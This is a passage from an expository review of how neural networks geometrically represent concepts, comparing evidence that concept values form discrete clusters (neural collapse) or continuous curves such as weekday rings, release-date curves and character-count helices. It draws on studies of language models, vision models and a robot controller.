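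They found four changes, which they named neural collapse:

- The activations for each class converge on their class mean, so the variation within the class approaches zero.
- The class means, measured from the mean of all activations, approach equal lengths and equal angles.
- The readout's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's answer becomes simply the class whose mean is nearest.

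Equal angles between class means can be large or small. If K class means have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K−1)c. This cannot be negative, so c is at least −1/(K−1). In neural collapse, c reaches this limit, so the class means end up as far apart as K equally spaced directions can be.

For K = 4 the limit is −1/3. In the standard form that Papyan and colleagues give, the four means are

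(0.866, −0.289, −0.289, −0.289)
(−0.289, 0.866, −0.289, −0.289)
(−0.289, −0.289, 0.866, −0.289)
(−0.289, −0.289, −0.289, 0.866)

Each of the four means has length 1, since 0.75 + 3 × 0.083 = 1. The dot product of any two is 2 × 0.866 × (−0.289) + 2 × 0.083 = −0.333, so the angle between them is 109.5 degrees. The coordinates of each mean add up to zero, so the four means fit in three dimensions, where they are the corners of a regular tetrahedron with edges of length 1.63.

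In neural collapse, the class means are all equally far apart, so their distances can't reflect any order among the classes. With seven classes, the angle between any two means is 99.6 degrees and the means need six dimensions, whereas seven points on a ring need only two. If weekdays collapsed completely, Tuesday would be as far from Monday as from Friday, as in Tiblias and colleagues' cluster hypothesis. However, tight clusters and equal spacing can each occur without the other. The weekday centroids in language models keep their calendar order, so even very compact weekday clusters would have the tightness of neural collapse but not its equal spacing.

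Collapse can also be partial. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that its properties begin to appear before the network has learned all its training labels and then strengthen gradually. A more serious limit is that the 2020 measurements used training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, did not collapse on test images.

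The two papers also differ on whether collapse helps. Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy and resistance to attacks improved as collapse progressed. The 2022 paper describes several settings in which more collapse on the training data accompanied worse performance on test data or on a new task. The result for new tasks is easier to explain, because a network that has discarded everything except ten labels retains little other information about the picture. Collapse is therefore good evidence that training can produce extreme clusters, but much weaker evidence that a network always benefits from them.

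### A constant factor per layer

Neural collapse describes one layer as training proceeds. Hangfeng He and Weijie Su (2023), in *A law of data separation in deep learning*, looked instead at successive layers of a trained classifier. They compared the scatter within classes with the scatter between class means, and found that the ratio falls by a roughly constant factor at each layer. If the ratio is S₀ at the start and the factor is ρ, then after l layers it is

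Sₗ = ρˡ S₀

Suppose two classes form Gaussian clouds of equal width, and the ratio of within-class to between-class variance along the line joining their centres starts at 50 and halves at each layer. The clouds have separate density peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, which corresponds to a ratio below 1. The ratio is 1.56 after five layers and 0.78 after six, so the second peak first appears at the sixth layer. After ten layers the ratio is 0.049 and the centres are nine standard deviations apart. Clusters can therefore appear suddenly at some depth even when every layer reduces the ratio by the same proportion.

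The same arithmetic may explain why Cohen and colleagues saw most of the gain in capacity near the output. A quantity that doubles at each of ten layers gains half of its final value in the last layer. But capacity and the scatter ratio are different measures, so one could change by a constant factor per layer without the other doing so.

One small experiment suggests that progress is not always steady. In *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, Gu and Borovykh (2023) drew a straight line between the images in each of 25 same-class pairs and checked whether a ResNet50 assigned every point on the line to that class. It did so for 19 pairs at the input pixels, 14 in an early hidden layer and all 25 in the last layer. With so few pairs, the drop from 19 to 14 could easily be chance. Where a straight line failed, they always found a curved route that stayed within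 the class, so both images lay in one connected region.

Theorists are still working out what causes such regularities. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) concerns networks with no nonlinear step between layers. Such a network computes a single linear function regardless of its depth, so a law derived for it may not hold in a transformer.

### Do labels guarantee clusters?

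One objection is that the clusters come from the labels researchers use. They sort activations by class, and any group of points has a mean and a radius. Often the networks they study were also trained on those same classes, with a target in which every wrong answer is equally wrong. If a network is trained to separate categories, we should expect them to be separate in its last layer, and networks trained on continuous targets may form a different shape.

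Sorting activations into groups does not by itself make the groups compact, which is a good answer to the first half of the objection. Cohen and colleagues repeated their analysis after assigning images to classes at random. The shuffled clouds had nearly the same radius and dimension at every layer, close to those of the real classes at the pixels. An untrained AlexNet with the correct labels also showed very little improvement. The layers of a trained network make groups compact, but only groups whose members have something in common.

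Researchers can also look for clusters without using labels. *Beyond Scalars* did this in four vision transformers with the same architecture but different training, from ordinary classification to filling in missing pixels. The researchers compressed the activations to at most 50 dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, and then searched for dense regions. They found clusters in all four networks, including those trained without class labels. This evidence is limited because UMAP does not fully preserve density and the researchers chose its settings to make the clusters as distinct as possible.

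Among the four networks compared, the more supervision a network had received, the less semantic structure its activations showed. This is the opposite of what one would expect if labels were the source of all structure. Neural collapse may explain this, because a classifier that pushes all its classes equally far apart loses the information that a wolf is more like a dog than like a teapot.

The second half of the objection, about the training target, is harder to answer. BERT's original training used no part-of-speech labels, but predicting a word requires predicting its part of speech, so that category was implicit in the target. The fact that parts of speech became more separable at the blanks therefore doesn't show that clusters form independently of the target. When the researchers then trained BERT to label parts of speech, the trend for visible words reversed and capacity rose through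 the layers, so changing the target changed which clusters tightened.

The same study included one numerical concept, a word's depth in its sentence's grammatical tree. The researchers sorted activations into 22 depths and measured capacity as they had for the other groups. Capacity for depth generally fell from layer to layer, even at the blanks, where every other kind of group became more separable. They suggest that a measure designed for classification may miss the structure of a numerical concept. Another possibility is that grammatical depth does little to help BERT fill in a word. In either case, the study's strong evidence that categories form compact clusters did not extend to its one ordered concept.

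## The case that concept values lie along continuous curves

Grammatical depth, the one ordered concept in the BERT study, fitted poorly into clusters. Researchers who favour curves start with ordered concepts, such as dates, counts, angles and distances. They think a network places neighbouring values next to each other along the whole scale, forming a curve, and that later layers compute with positions on that curve. The simplest curve in their evidence is a ring in a plane. Others twist through six dimensions or extend into surfaces.

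### Rings for weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the weekday ring in a search that used no labels. They started with sparse autoencoders, programs that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A concept that lies on a circle takes up a plane, and an autoencoder tends to cover that plane with many directions at small angles to one another. The researchers therefore grouped directions that point nearly the same way. For each group, they plotted only the part of the activations that its directions account for.

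Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 directions in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half of the groups. Three formed rings, one with the weekdays in order, one with the months and one with the years of the twentieth century. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, a larger open-weight model, they inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 groups and found rings for the weekdays and months again, but no other shape as clear. These results are good evidence that such rings exist, but not that most concepts look like them. The researchers could not tell whether such shapes are rare or their method misses most of them.

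A plane can also represent two unrelated quantities, such as latitude and longitude, or several things that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. To test for the first, the researchers rotated the axes to find the angle at which the two coordinates carry the least information about each other. To test for the second, they searched for the thin band that contains the most points. On a ring, the coordinates stay dependent at every angle and no thin band contains many points. The weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of the 1,000 groups on a combined score. But these tests cannot distinguish a ring from seven tight clusters at the corners of a heptagon, because a straight line passes through at most two of the corners.

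In the plots, the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon and the months at the corners of a dodecagon, with gaps between neighbours. In Mistral, a few other words fall into these gaps: "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. Engels and colleagues also gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early version of each day lay closer to the day before, and the late version closer to the day after. They took this as a sign that the ring represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues later challenged this reading by testing the arcs between the days.

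To test whether the models use the ring, Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then changed the day's position on the ring to that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. The plane from the unlabelled search worked almost as well as one fitted to the weekdays.

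These experiments show that the plane of the ring matters to the output. They do not show that the arcs between corners matter, because they move the activation from one corner to another. A model can also have a ring without being able to do calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 has one, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, about what guessing would give.

### Release dates and places

Release dates can fall anywhere in a year, so they don't leave the wide gaps that a concept with only seven or twelve values does. Modell took 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, fed their names to Llama 2 7B, and recorded the activation at the last token of each name.

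The analysis relies on a simple property of straight lines. Suppose the mean activation for year z is

φ(z) = c + z u

where c is a fixed point and u a fixed direction. A linear readout with weights w then gives

w · φ(z) = w · c + z (w · u)

which can only rise or fall steadily with the year. It cannot be high for the 1970s and low both before and after. If a linear readout can recover such a function, the years do not lie on a straight line. Modell's method searches for every function of the year that a linear readout can predict, and builds the curve from those functions.

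At layer 16 of 32, the easiest function to read was close to the year itself, but others were readable too. Modell rotated the first five so that each was large for only part of the period, and together they roughly separated the decades. The curve therefore bends through several dimensions. On works left out of the fitting, the readouts accounted for between 34% and 44% of the variance in each of the five functions (R² of 0.34 to 0.44), so individual works scatter widely around the curve. The method also penalises sharp bends, so gradual change from one year to the next is partly an assumption of the fit, although the data determine how strong the penalty is.

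The same procedure gave a curved sheet for 17,381 places in the mainland United States, and many of the rotated functions corresponded to individual states. For the release dates, Modell also tried to move the model's answers towards a chosen year by adding points on the fitted curve to the activations, with some success.

### How a language model counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* traces a curve from its construction in the first layers to its effect on the output. The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. The word "tin" and the space before it would bring the line to 46, so it fits. "Aluminum" would bring it to 51, so a line break has to come first. The input consists of tokens, which carry no character counts, so the network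 has to compute the length of the line.

The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. The researchers then averaged the layer-2 activations for each number of characters since the last break, from 1 to 150, and found that six dimensions contain 95% of the variance among the 150 means. The means follow a twisting curve in those dimensions, which looks like a helix in the first three. A linear probe recovers the count with an R² of 0.985, so anyone relying on the probe could easily have concluded that the counts lie on a straight line.

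Individual activations encode the count less precisely than the means do. A classifier trained to choose among 150 counts had a typical error of 5 characters. If we treat that error as the standard deviation along the curve, the clouds for 42 and 43 characters overlap almost completely, and only counts more than about ten apart could form separate peaks. With this much noise, the 150 counts could not form 150 distinct blobs the way the seven weekdays can form seven.

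A sparse dictionary for the same model contains ten directions that respond to the character count, each over its own range. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Two directions are active for most counts, and their changing mixture reproduces the curve, with slight kinks near the directions.

The curve is built by attention heads, transformer components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, weighting each one. Five heads in the first layer do most of the initial counting. Roughly speaking, each estimates how many tokens have passed since the last break, multiplies by an average token length of about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the lines point in different directions and their sum is curved. These five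 heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

The network then has to compare the count with the line width, which it computes from earlier lines and stores on a second curve at the line-break tokens. Other attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, make the comparison. A head computes its attention weights from the dot product of the current activation and the earlier one, after multiplying each by a different matrix. Before this multiplication, the two curves are poorly aligned, and the cosine between a count and the equal width is at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the best-matching pairs have a cosine close to 1, and each count matches a width slightly larger than itself.

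A simplified version with both curves on a circle shows why this works. Put a count of i characters at an angle of 2i degrees and a width of k characters at 2k degrees, and let the head rotate the count by 16 degrees. The dot product is then

cos( 2k − 2i − 16 )

with the angle in degrees. It reaches its maximum of 1 when k − i = 8, whatever the width. With 42 characters on a 50-character line, the head attends strongly to the previous line break. With only 20 characters on the line, the dot product falls to cos 44° = 0.72. If both quantities lay on straight lines through the origin, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which has no peak near the end of the line.

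One boundary head can't separate all the values for the number of characters remaining, because its output is similar on both sides of a peak. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gives much the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Other heads in the same layer use different rotations, and the sum of all the heads' outputs separates the values. As the number of characters remaining changes, this sum follows a new curve that lies mostly in two dimensions.

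At about 90% of the model's depth, the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat border can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. The researchers drew such a border using averages and tested it on real text. Given one position that should have a line break and one that should not, it ranked the two correctly 91% of the time. The computation uses curves in its earlier steps but ends in a linear decision between two classes, as we would expect from the argument for clusters.

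The researchers also erased the six-dimensional subspace, which substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the mean activation for 42 characters with that for another count changed whether the model broke the line. In listings of code changes, the string "@@" marks a place where counting might restart. When the researchers inserted it into ordinary prose, the heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the prediction failed. Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tried had a smaller effect.

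### Surfaces for the mean and spread of a series

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied two variables that are continuous by construction, the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from such a distribution, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. Neither value appears in the text, so the model has to infer both. The model has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so its probabilities for the next number can be plotted as a curve and compared with the true distribution. After about 100 numbers, the two are close.

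The researchers first varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, then varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. Near the end of the model's 16 layers, the activations followed two strongly bent curves, roughly at right angles to each other. Similar shapes appeared in other models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families.

Varying both quantities at once gives a surface. The simplest surface would be one curve carried along the other without changing shape, so that the centroids c satisfy

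c(μ, σ) = c(μ, 100) + c(500, σ) − c(500, 100)

for every mean μ and standard deviation σ. Sarfati and colleagues computed the right-hand side from their two curves, and the results missed the measured centroids. The effect of changing the mean therefore depends on the standard deviation. This is a problem for the common assumption, which Modell's method also makes, that the contributions of separate concepts simply add up.

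In another experiment, the researchers gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 and then switched the mean to 700. The mean of the predicted distribution adjusted quickly, but its standard deviation first grew and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. The curve puts the means in order, but when the evidence changed abruptly, the activations left the curve and crossed a region of high standard deviation.

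### Seven variables in a robot controller

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* covers seven variables in MolmoBot, a network that the researchers ran in a simulator. MolmoBot has two parts of 36 layers each. The first, a vision-language model, processes camera images and a written instruction. The second, the action expert, draws on the first, also receives the robot arm's joint readings, and produces the arm's movements.

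#### Gripper, contact and stage of the task

At layer 32 of the action expert, activations from ordinary tasks formed a separate cloud for each of the gripper's two states, not a curve. The researchers then searched for small changes to an activation that would reverse the gripper command while keeping the arm still. These changes pointed from each cloud towards the other, and a single direction accounted for about 70% of their variance. The search used only the network's output, so its agreement with the clouds is good evidence that the separation between them affects what the robot does. At layer 9, such changes could still reverse the command, but they no longer pointed from one cloud to the other.

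Activations also formed two groups according to whether there was contact with the object. A linear classifier recognised contact with 91.3% accuracy, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common answer. It still performed well above chance when the researchers moved the object into or out of the gripper at unusual moments, so it was not relying only on how far the task had progressed.

The four stages of a task (reach, grasp, transport and place) each formed a cluster. The network seems to infer the stage from recent movement. When the researchers gave the network the same camera frames twice, as if the arm had stopped, activations during a reach shifted towards the grasp cluster, and the share of commands to close the gripper rose by 43 percentage points.

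#### Wrist angle

The researchers rotated the wrist through its full range, from −172.8 to +172.8 degrees, with everything else fixed, and recorded the activations in layer 9 of the action expert. The activations followed an open arc whose ends lay far apart, although the wrist orientations at those ends are only 14 degrees apart.

The paper attributes the gap to the joint's limits, but also notes that the action expert receives the angle as a plain number. This alone could explain the gap, since −172.8 and +172.8 are as far apart as two readings can be. The researchers then overrode the limit in the simulator and turned the wrist through a full circle. Afterward, the camera images were the same as at the start, but the joint reading and the activation in the action expert were not. The activation in the vision-language model necessarily returned to its starting point, because that part receives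 only images and text.

When the researchers shifted the encoded angle, the next movement unexpectedly turned the wrist the opposite way, by about a third of a degree for each degree of shift. A controller that adjusted the wrist based on a misread angle would do the same.

#### Position

Positions gave the flattest shapes. The researchers moved the robot's hand and the target object to many places and fitted linear readouts of their coordinates. Three dimensions were enough for each. In houses left out of the fitting, the hand readout reached an R² of 0.92 at layer 20 of the vision-language model, and the target readout reached 0.75 at layer 21. Part of the target's score comes from differences in table height between scenes. Within a scene, the target's score falls to 0.57, while the hand's stays at 0.92.

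These subspaces are nearly Euclidean, so they roughly preserve the relative distances and angles of real space. When the hand or target moves, the shift in the activation can be predicted fairly well by rotating the movement and scaling it uniformly, and straight movements stay nearly straight. The action expert is more accurate, with an R² of 0.998 for the hand, but its representation of space is stretched more in some directions than in others.

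The researchers found this flatness in three dimensions chosen because they predict position linearly, so the full activations may still bend, as a helix does, in directions that the readout ignores.

#### Distance

Distance to the target is a single number, but a robot needs it at two scales. An error of several centimetres hardly matters during the approach but can ruin a grasp. The researchers trained one linear probe on distances below 15 cm and another on distances from 15 to 70 cm. When they erased 32 directions that carried information about the longer distances, the R² for those distances fell from 0.84 to nearly zero, while the R² for the shorter ones was still 0.71. Erasing the short-range directions had the opposite effect.

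The short-range and long-range probes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.04. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, because two copies of the same probe, trained on different houses, had a cosine of only about 0.18. The researchers also made artificial activations that encoded distance along a single direction, and the short-range and long-range probes trained on these were nearly parallel, with cosines above 0.9. Because the probes trained on real activations are so noisy, the erasure test is stronger evidence for two scales.

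The activations form an L when plotted on the two scales. Its corner is at 15 cm because the researchers set the boundary there, and other boundaries up to about 30 cm also gave nearly perpendicular probes. A curve that turns gradually through a right angle would fit these results just as well as a sharp corner.

#### Other robots

The researchers repeated part of the analysis with recordings from real robots, using MolmoBot and two other controllers, π0.5 and MolmoAct2. They could measure only four of the variables there: gripper state, wrist angle, hand position and distance. Each had a similar shape across the three models, with the closest agreement for the gripper and the weakest for the wrist. For π0.5 and MolmoAct2, the wrist values would form an open arc even if the full shape were a circle, because the recorded angles run only from −79 to +84 degrees, less than half a turn.

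### How closely the values were sampled

The evidence for a continuous curve depends on how many values lie along it, and the studies differ greatly in this respect.

| Concept | Sampling of values | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays and months | 7 and 12 values | Rings |
| Release dates | 29,503 works over 70 years | Curve in several dimensions |
| Characters on a line | 150 counts | Twisting curve, mostly in 6 dimensions |
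| Mean of a number series | 9 means, in steps of 50 | Strongly bent curve |
| Gripper state | 2 states | Two clouds |
| Wrist angle | 39 angles | Open arc |
| Position of the hand | Up to 10 poses in each of 945 scenes | Nearly flat 3-dimensional space |
| Distance to the target | 67,778 states within 70 cm | Two nearly perpendicular scales |

The weekday and month rings rest on a few centroids because there are only seven weekdays and twelve months. The curve of means also rests on a few centroids, but only because Sarfati and colleagues used steps of 50; a mean of 325 could also be tested. The sampled means were easy to tell apart in the last layer, where a linear classifier assigned activations to the right one of the nine with 99% accuracy. An average of 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100 typically differs from the true mean by only 10. If the network's estimate is about that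 accurate, this experiment left most of the space between neighbouring means empty, and a smooth curve through the nine centroids is an interpolation.

Even densely sampled points can form a smooth curve when the underlying activations are clustered, if each point is an average. Suppose a network sorted line lengths into ten clusters, and the share of activations in each cluster changed gradually with the number of characters. The 150 means would then move smoothly from one cluster centre to the next, although no single activation lay between them. In the wrist sweep, each of the 39 points is a single activation from one scene, recorded at steps of about 9 degrees, so averaging cannot have produced the arc.

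## Why a curve of concept values bends, and when a straight line is enough

The main rival to the curved account is the linear representation hypothesis, under which each concept has one direction in hidden space and its value is the distance along that direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, up from 16 two years earlier.

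The strong version of the hypothesis holds that networks represent all features as directions, so a single counterexample, such as weekdays arranged in a ring, refutes it. The weak version claims this only for some features, so no counterexample can rule it out. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. Claims this specific allow some concepts to lie on straight lines and others on curves, and we can ask why they differ.

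### The evidence for straight lines

The idea draws heavily on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, or list of numbers. Subtracting "queen" from "king" gives nearly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one direction represented gender. The pattern doesn't always hold. GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, solved 75% of such analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. Language models provide better examples, and Lee and colleagues list directions for sentiment, truthfulness and many other concepts. When researchers amplified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, its answers focused more on the bridge.

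Most of these concepts have only two values, and two points always lie on a straight line, so the useful test is whether the line has the same direction in every context. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of "linear". Whenever two inputs differ only by swapping one value for another, their activations must differ by a multiple of one fixed vector. But each pair of values may have its own vector, so the values of a "linear" concept can still lie on a curve. For example, a ring of weekdays that keeps its shape in every context would meet this definition.

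Place and time are a harder test because they vary continuously. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of places, people and works through Llama 2 and trained linear probes to recover coordinates or dates. In the largest model, the probes reached an R² of 0.91 for places around the world and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books. Probes built from a small neural network, which can also read nonlinear relationships, scored 0.93 and 0.88. Because the scores barely changed, the researchers saw strong evidence that the model represents place and time linearly, or at least in a linearly readable way.

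A probe could also draw a map from clusters that don't encode where places are. If the model has a separate direction for each country, a probe could weight each direction by that country's latitude and longitude, which would put every place at the centre of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. The largest model's error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, where guessing would score 0.5. The probe still put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others, but not in the right place. The researchers call this weak evidence that the model represents geography, since clusters for larger regions could have the same effect.

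### How a linear probe reads a curve

A linear probe can read a concept's value from a curve as long as the curve keeps moving forward along one direction. Suppose a concept runs from x = −1 to x = 1 and one coordinate of the activation is sin(πx/2), which always rises but flattens towards both ends. A straight-line fit to that coordinate alone recovers x with an R² of 0.986, however much the curve bends in other dimensions, so a more flexible probe can do only slightly better. Gurnee and Tegmark's comparison is therefore good evidence that dates are easy to read, but it does little to show that they lie on a line.

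A linear probe can read a concept's value more accurately when the curve spans more dimensions. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studied curves whose coordinates are waves of increasing frequency. A linear probe can add these waves together to approximate the concept value x, as a Fourier series does. For a finely divided cycle such as the days of the year, numbered from 1 January, the first wave gives an R² of 0.61 and the first five give 0.89. A cycle like this is hard to fit because the numbers jump from 365 back to 1 while the curve closes smoothly.

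Modell found that the release dates in Llama 2 7B lie along a bent curve, using readouts that would be impossible if the dates lay on a straight line. In the same model, Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probe for release dates reached an R² of 0.79. Both results can be right, because a curve can bend through several dimensions while advancing steadily along one of them.

A straight line is enough when later layers need only the value itself, a threshold on it or its difference from another value. A robot controller can subtract the hand's position from the target's with only linear operations, and the positions in MolmoBot formed a nearly flat space. The line-breaking model needs a signal that peaks near the end of a line of text, so its counts have to lie on a curve.

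### Similarity and distance along the curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* relates the distance between two concept values to the angle between their representations. The theory scales each representation to length 1 and makes two assumptions:

- Each value has its own point, and the point moves continuously as the value changes.
- For nearby values, the cosine of the angle between their points depends only on the squared distance d² between the values, and falls as that distance grows.

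The main result follows in a few steps. Two identical values have a cosine of 1, so for a small distance d the cosine is about 1 − cd², where c measures how fast similarity falls. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, which here is 2cd². A small step d in the concept therefore moves the representation by √(2c) × d. Adding up many small steps gives

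length of the curve = √(2c) × length of the path in the concept

The shortest route along the curve therefore matches the shortest route through the concept, up to a choice of units.

This also explains why a long scale has to bend. Suppose the cosine between two years is exp(−d²/200), so that years a decade apart have a similarity of 0.61. Then c is 1/200 and √(2c) is 0.1, so by the theorem a century's curve is 10 units long, though the theorem doesn't determine the curve's path. No two points on a sphere of radius 1 are more than 2 apart, and a full circle around it is only 6.28 long, so the curve has to wind through extra dimensions to avoid overlapping itself. If similarity fell ten times more slowly with distance, the curve would be 1 unit long and could be a gentle arc.

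The researchers tested the theory on colours and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, and on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small. They estimated distances along each curve by tracing paths through neighbouring points. For dates, these distances correlated at 0.97 with the number of days apart, counted round the year. The distances for colours matched the colour wheel less closely.

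The years lay in almost perfect order, but the distances between them did not match the number of years separating them, because recent years were more spread out. The researchers then replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years between it and 2019, when GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910, and the correlation rises to 0.99.

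That fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one had failed. One can always relabel the points on a single curve so that the labels match distances along it. The result for dates is more convincing because the calendar distances were fixed in advance. Neither result tests whether a path connects the blobs, because the theory assumes continuity.

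### Rings from word statistics

Karkada and colleagues trace the similarities back to the training text. They begin with word embeddings, which depend only on how often pairs of words occur near each other. For every pair, they compare the actual frequency P(i, j) with the frequency expected if the words were unrelated:

M(i, j) ≈ log( P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) )

Training finds vectors whose dot products match this table as closely as the number of dimensions allows. The best solution uses the table's leading eigenvectors. Multiplying an eigenvector by the table only rescales it, by a factor called its eigenvalue. The square root of the eigenvalue sets how far that eigenvector stretches the embedding.

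The key assumption is that how closely two months are related depends only on the time between them, so January and March are as closely related as June and August. Because of this symmetry, each row of the table is the row above it shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such table are waves.

Take seven days with a similarity of 1 to themselves, 0.6 to their neighbours, 0.3 at two days' distance and 0.1 at three. The eigenvalue of the wave that goes round k times a week is

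λₖ = 1 + 2 [ 0.6 cos(2πk/7) + 0.3 cos(4πk/7) + 0.1 cos(6πk/7) ]

The k = 0 wave has eigenvalue 3.0, but its value is the same for every day, so it only shifts all seven points together. The other waves come in sine and cosine pairs, and each pair places the days on a circle.

| Times round per week | Each eigenvalue | Share of remaining variance | Radius of circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 72% | 0.64 |
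| 2 | 0.32 | 16% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 12% | 0.27 |

The leading circle puts the days in calendar order and accounts for 72% of the variance, so a plot of the top two dimensions looks like a neat ring. In all the dimensions, the path from day to day is much more jagged. Neighbouring days are 0.89 apart, but days two steps apart are only 1.18 apart, compared with 1.79 if the path were straight. The path turns by 97 degrees at each day, compared with 51 degrees in the plane of the ring.

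The ring comes from differences in similarity between pairs of days. If every pair had a similarity of 0.33, the average of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, all six remaining eigenvalues would be 0.67. The days would be equally far apart, as in neural collapse, and no plane would capture more of the variation among them than any other. In real text, weekdays fall somewhere between these extremes, depending on how much more closely Monday is associated with Tuesday than with Friday.

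A word embedding has one point for each word, so this ring is seven points with nothing between them. If similar statistics shape the weekday ring in a language model, the calendar order of its days is not evidence of a path between them.

For a scale with two ends, such as historical years, the theory predicts an open curve. The researchers found that the association between years falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. The variance of each wave is then proportional to 1/(1 + σ²k²), where k is the wave's frequency and σ measures how slowly the association falls. Slow waves have the most variance and give the curve its broad bend, while faster ones add ripples.

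The researchers compared these predictions with embeddings they trained on Wikipedia and with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In both, months formed rings and years formed rippled curves. The Wikipedia curve has kinks at the two world wars, as expected if the heavy coverage of those years breaks the symmetry. The theory is less accurate about the overall size of the curves, partly because real word tables violate one of its simplifying assumptions. It also doesn't cover context, which matters in a transformer. In the Wikipedia embeddings, "May" is out of place because it is also a verb, but Gemma can use the rest of the sentence to tell the month from the verb.

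One experiment showed that the ring depends little on the months' direct links to each other. The researchers erased every association between two months from a table of 25,000 words, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings still put the months in a ring. They explain this by the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", so the rest of the vocabulary contains enough information to recover the months' order. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

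*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. If the statistics depend only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the same reasoning gives a sphere instead of a ring. The paper reproduces a spherical map of celestial objects that researchers had found in language models.

### Why the curve ripples

The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku need a different, or at least broader, explanation. No token means "42 characters into the line", so the similarities between counts can't come directly from associations between pairs of words. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* explains the ripples as a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping values distinguishable.

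If each of the 150 counts had its own perpendicular direction, every pair of counts would be equally easy to tell apart. But this would need 150 dimensions, and a small error in the count would move the activation to an unrelated direction. A straight line would need only one dimension, but neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to stand out from the noise, so count 150 would need a far longer vector than count 1. Transformers also rescale activations, which removes much of the benefit of long vectors. A curve that bends through a few dimensions can keep all the vectors about the same length and still leave room between neighbours.

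A simplified case with 150 counts on a closed loop shows how much the ripples separate neighbouring counts. On a plain circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.042 apart. If the squared length is instead divided equally between a circle that the counts go round once and another that they go round five times, the vectors still have length 1, but neighbours are 0.151 apart, 3.6 times as far. This takes four dimensions instead of two.

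The drawback of the faster wave is that it repeats every 30 counts. The cosine between two counts is −0.10 when they are 15 apart, but rises again to 0.65 when they are 30 apart. The researchers call this rise and fall "ringing", and they found a similar pattern in the similarities between the model's mean activations. A mechanism that responded to any high similarity could therefore confuse distant counts. In the model, the attention heads that compare counts with line widths largely suppress these weaker matches, because attention gives much more weight to the best match.

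The researchers reproduced the pattern without a language model. They started with 150 points in 150 dimensions, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. When they kept only the five dimensions that best preserved these similarities, the curve rippled. It also rippled in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. So we should expect ripples when many ordered values share a few dimensions, though neither model shows how training produces them.

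The ripples in the Wikipedia embeddings and in the character counts arise from much the same mathematics, in which a few waves approximate a large table of similarities. The similarities between years come from the text, while those between character counts reflect which values the network must keep apart to break lines correctly.

### Correlated words in a small space

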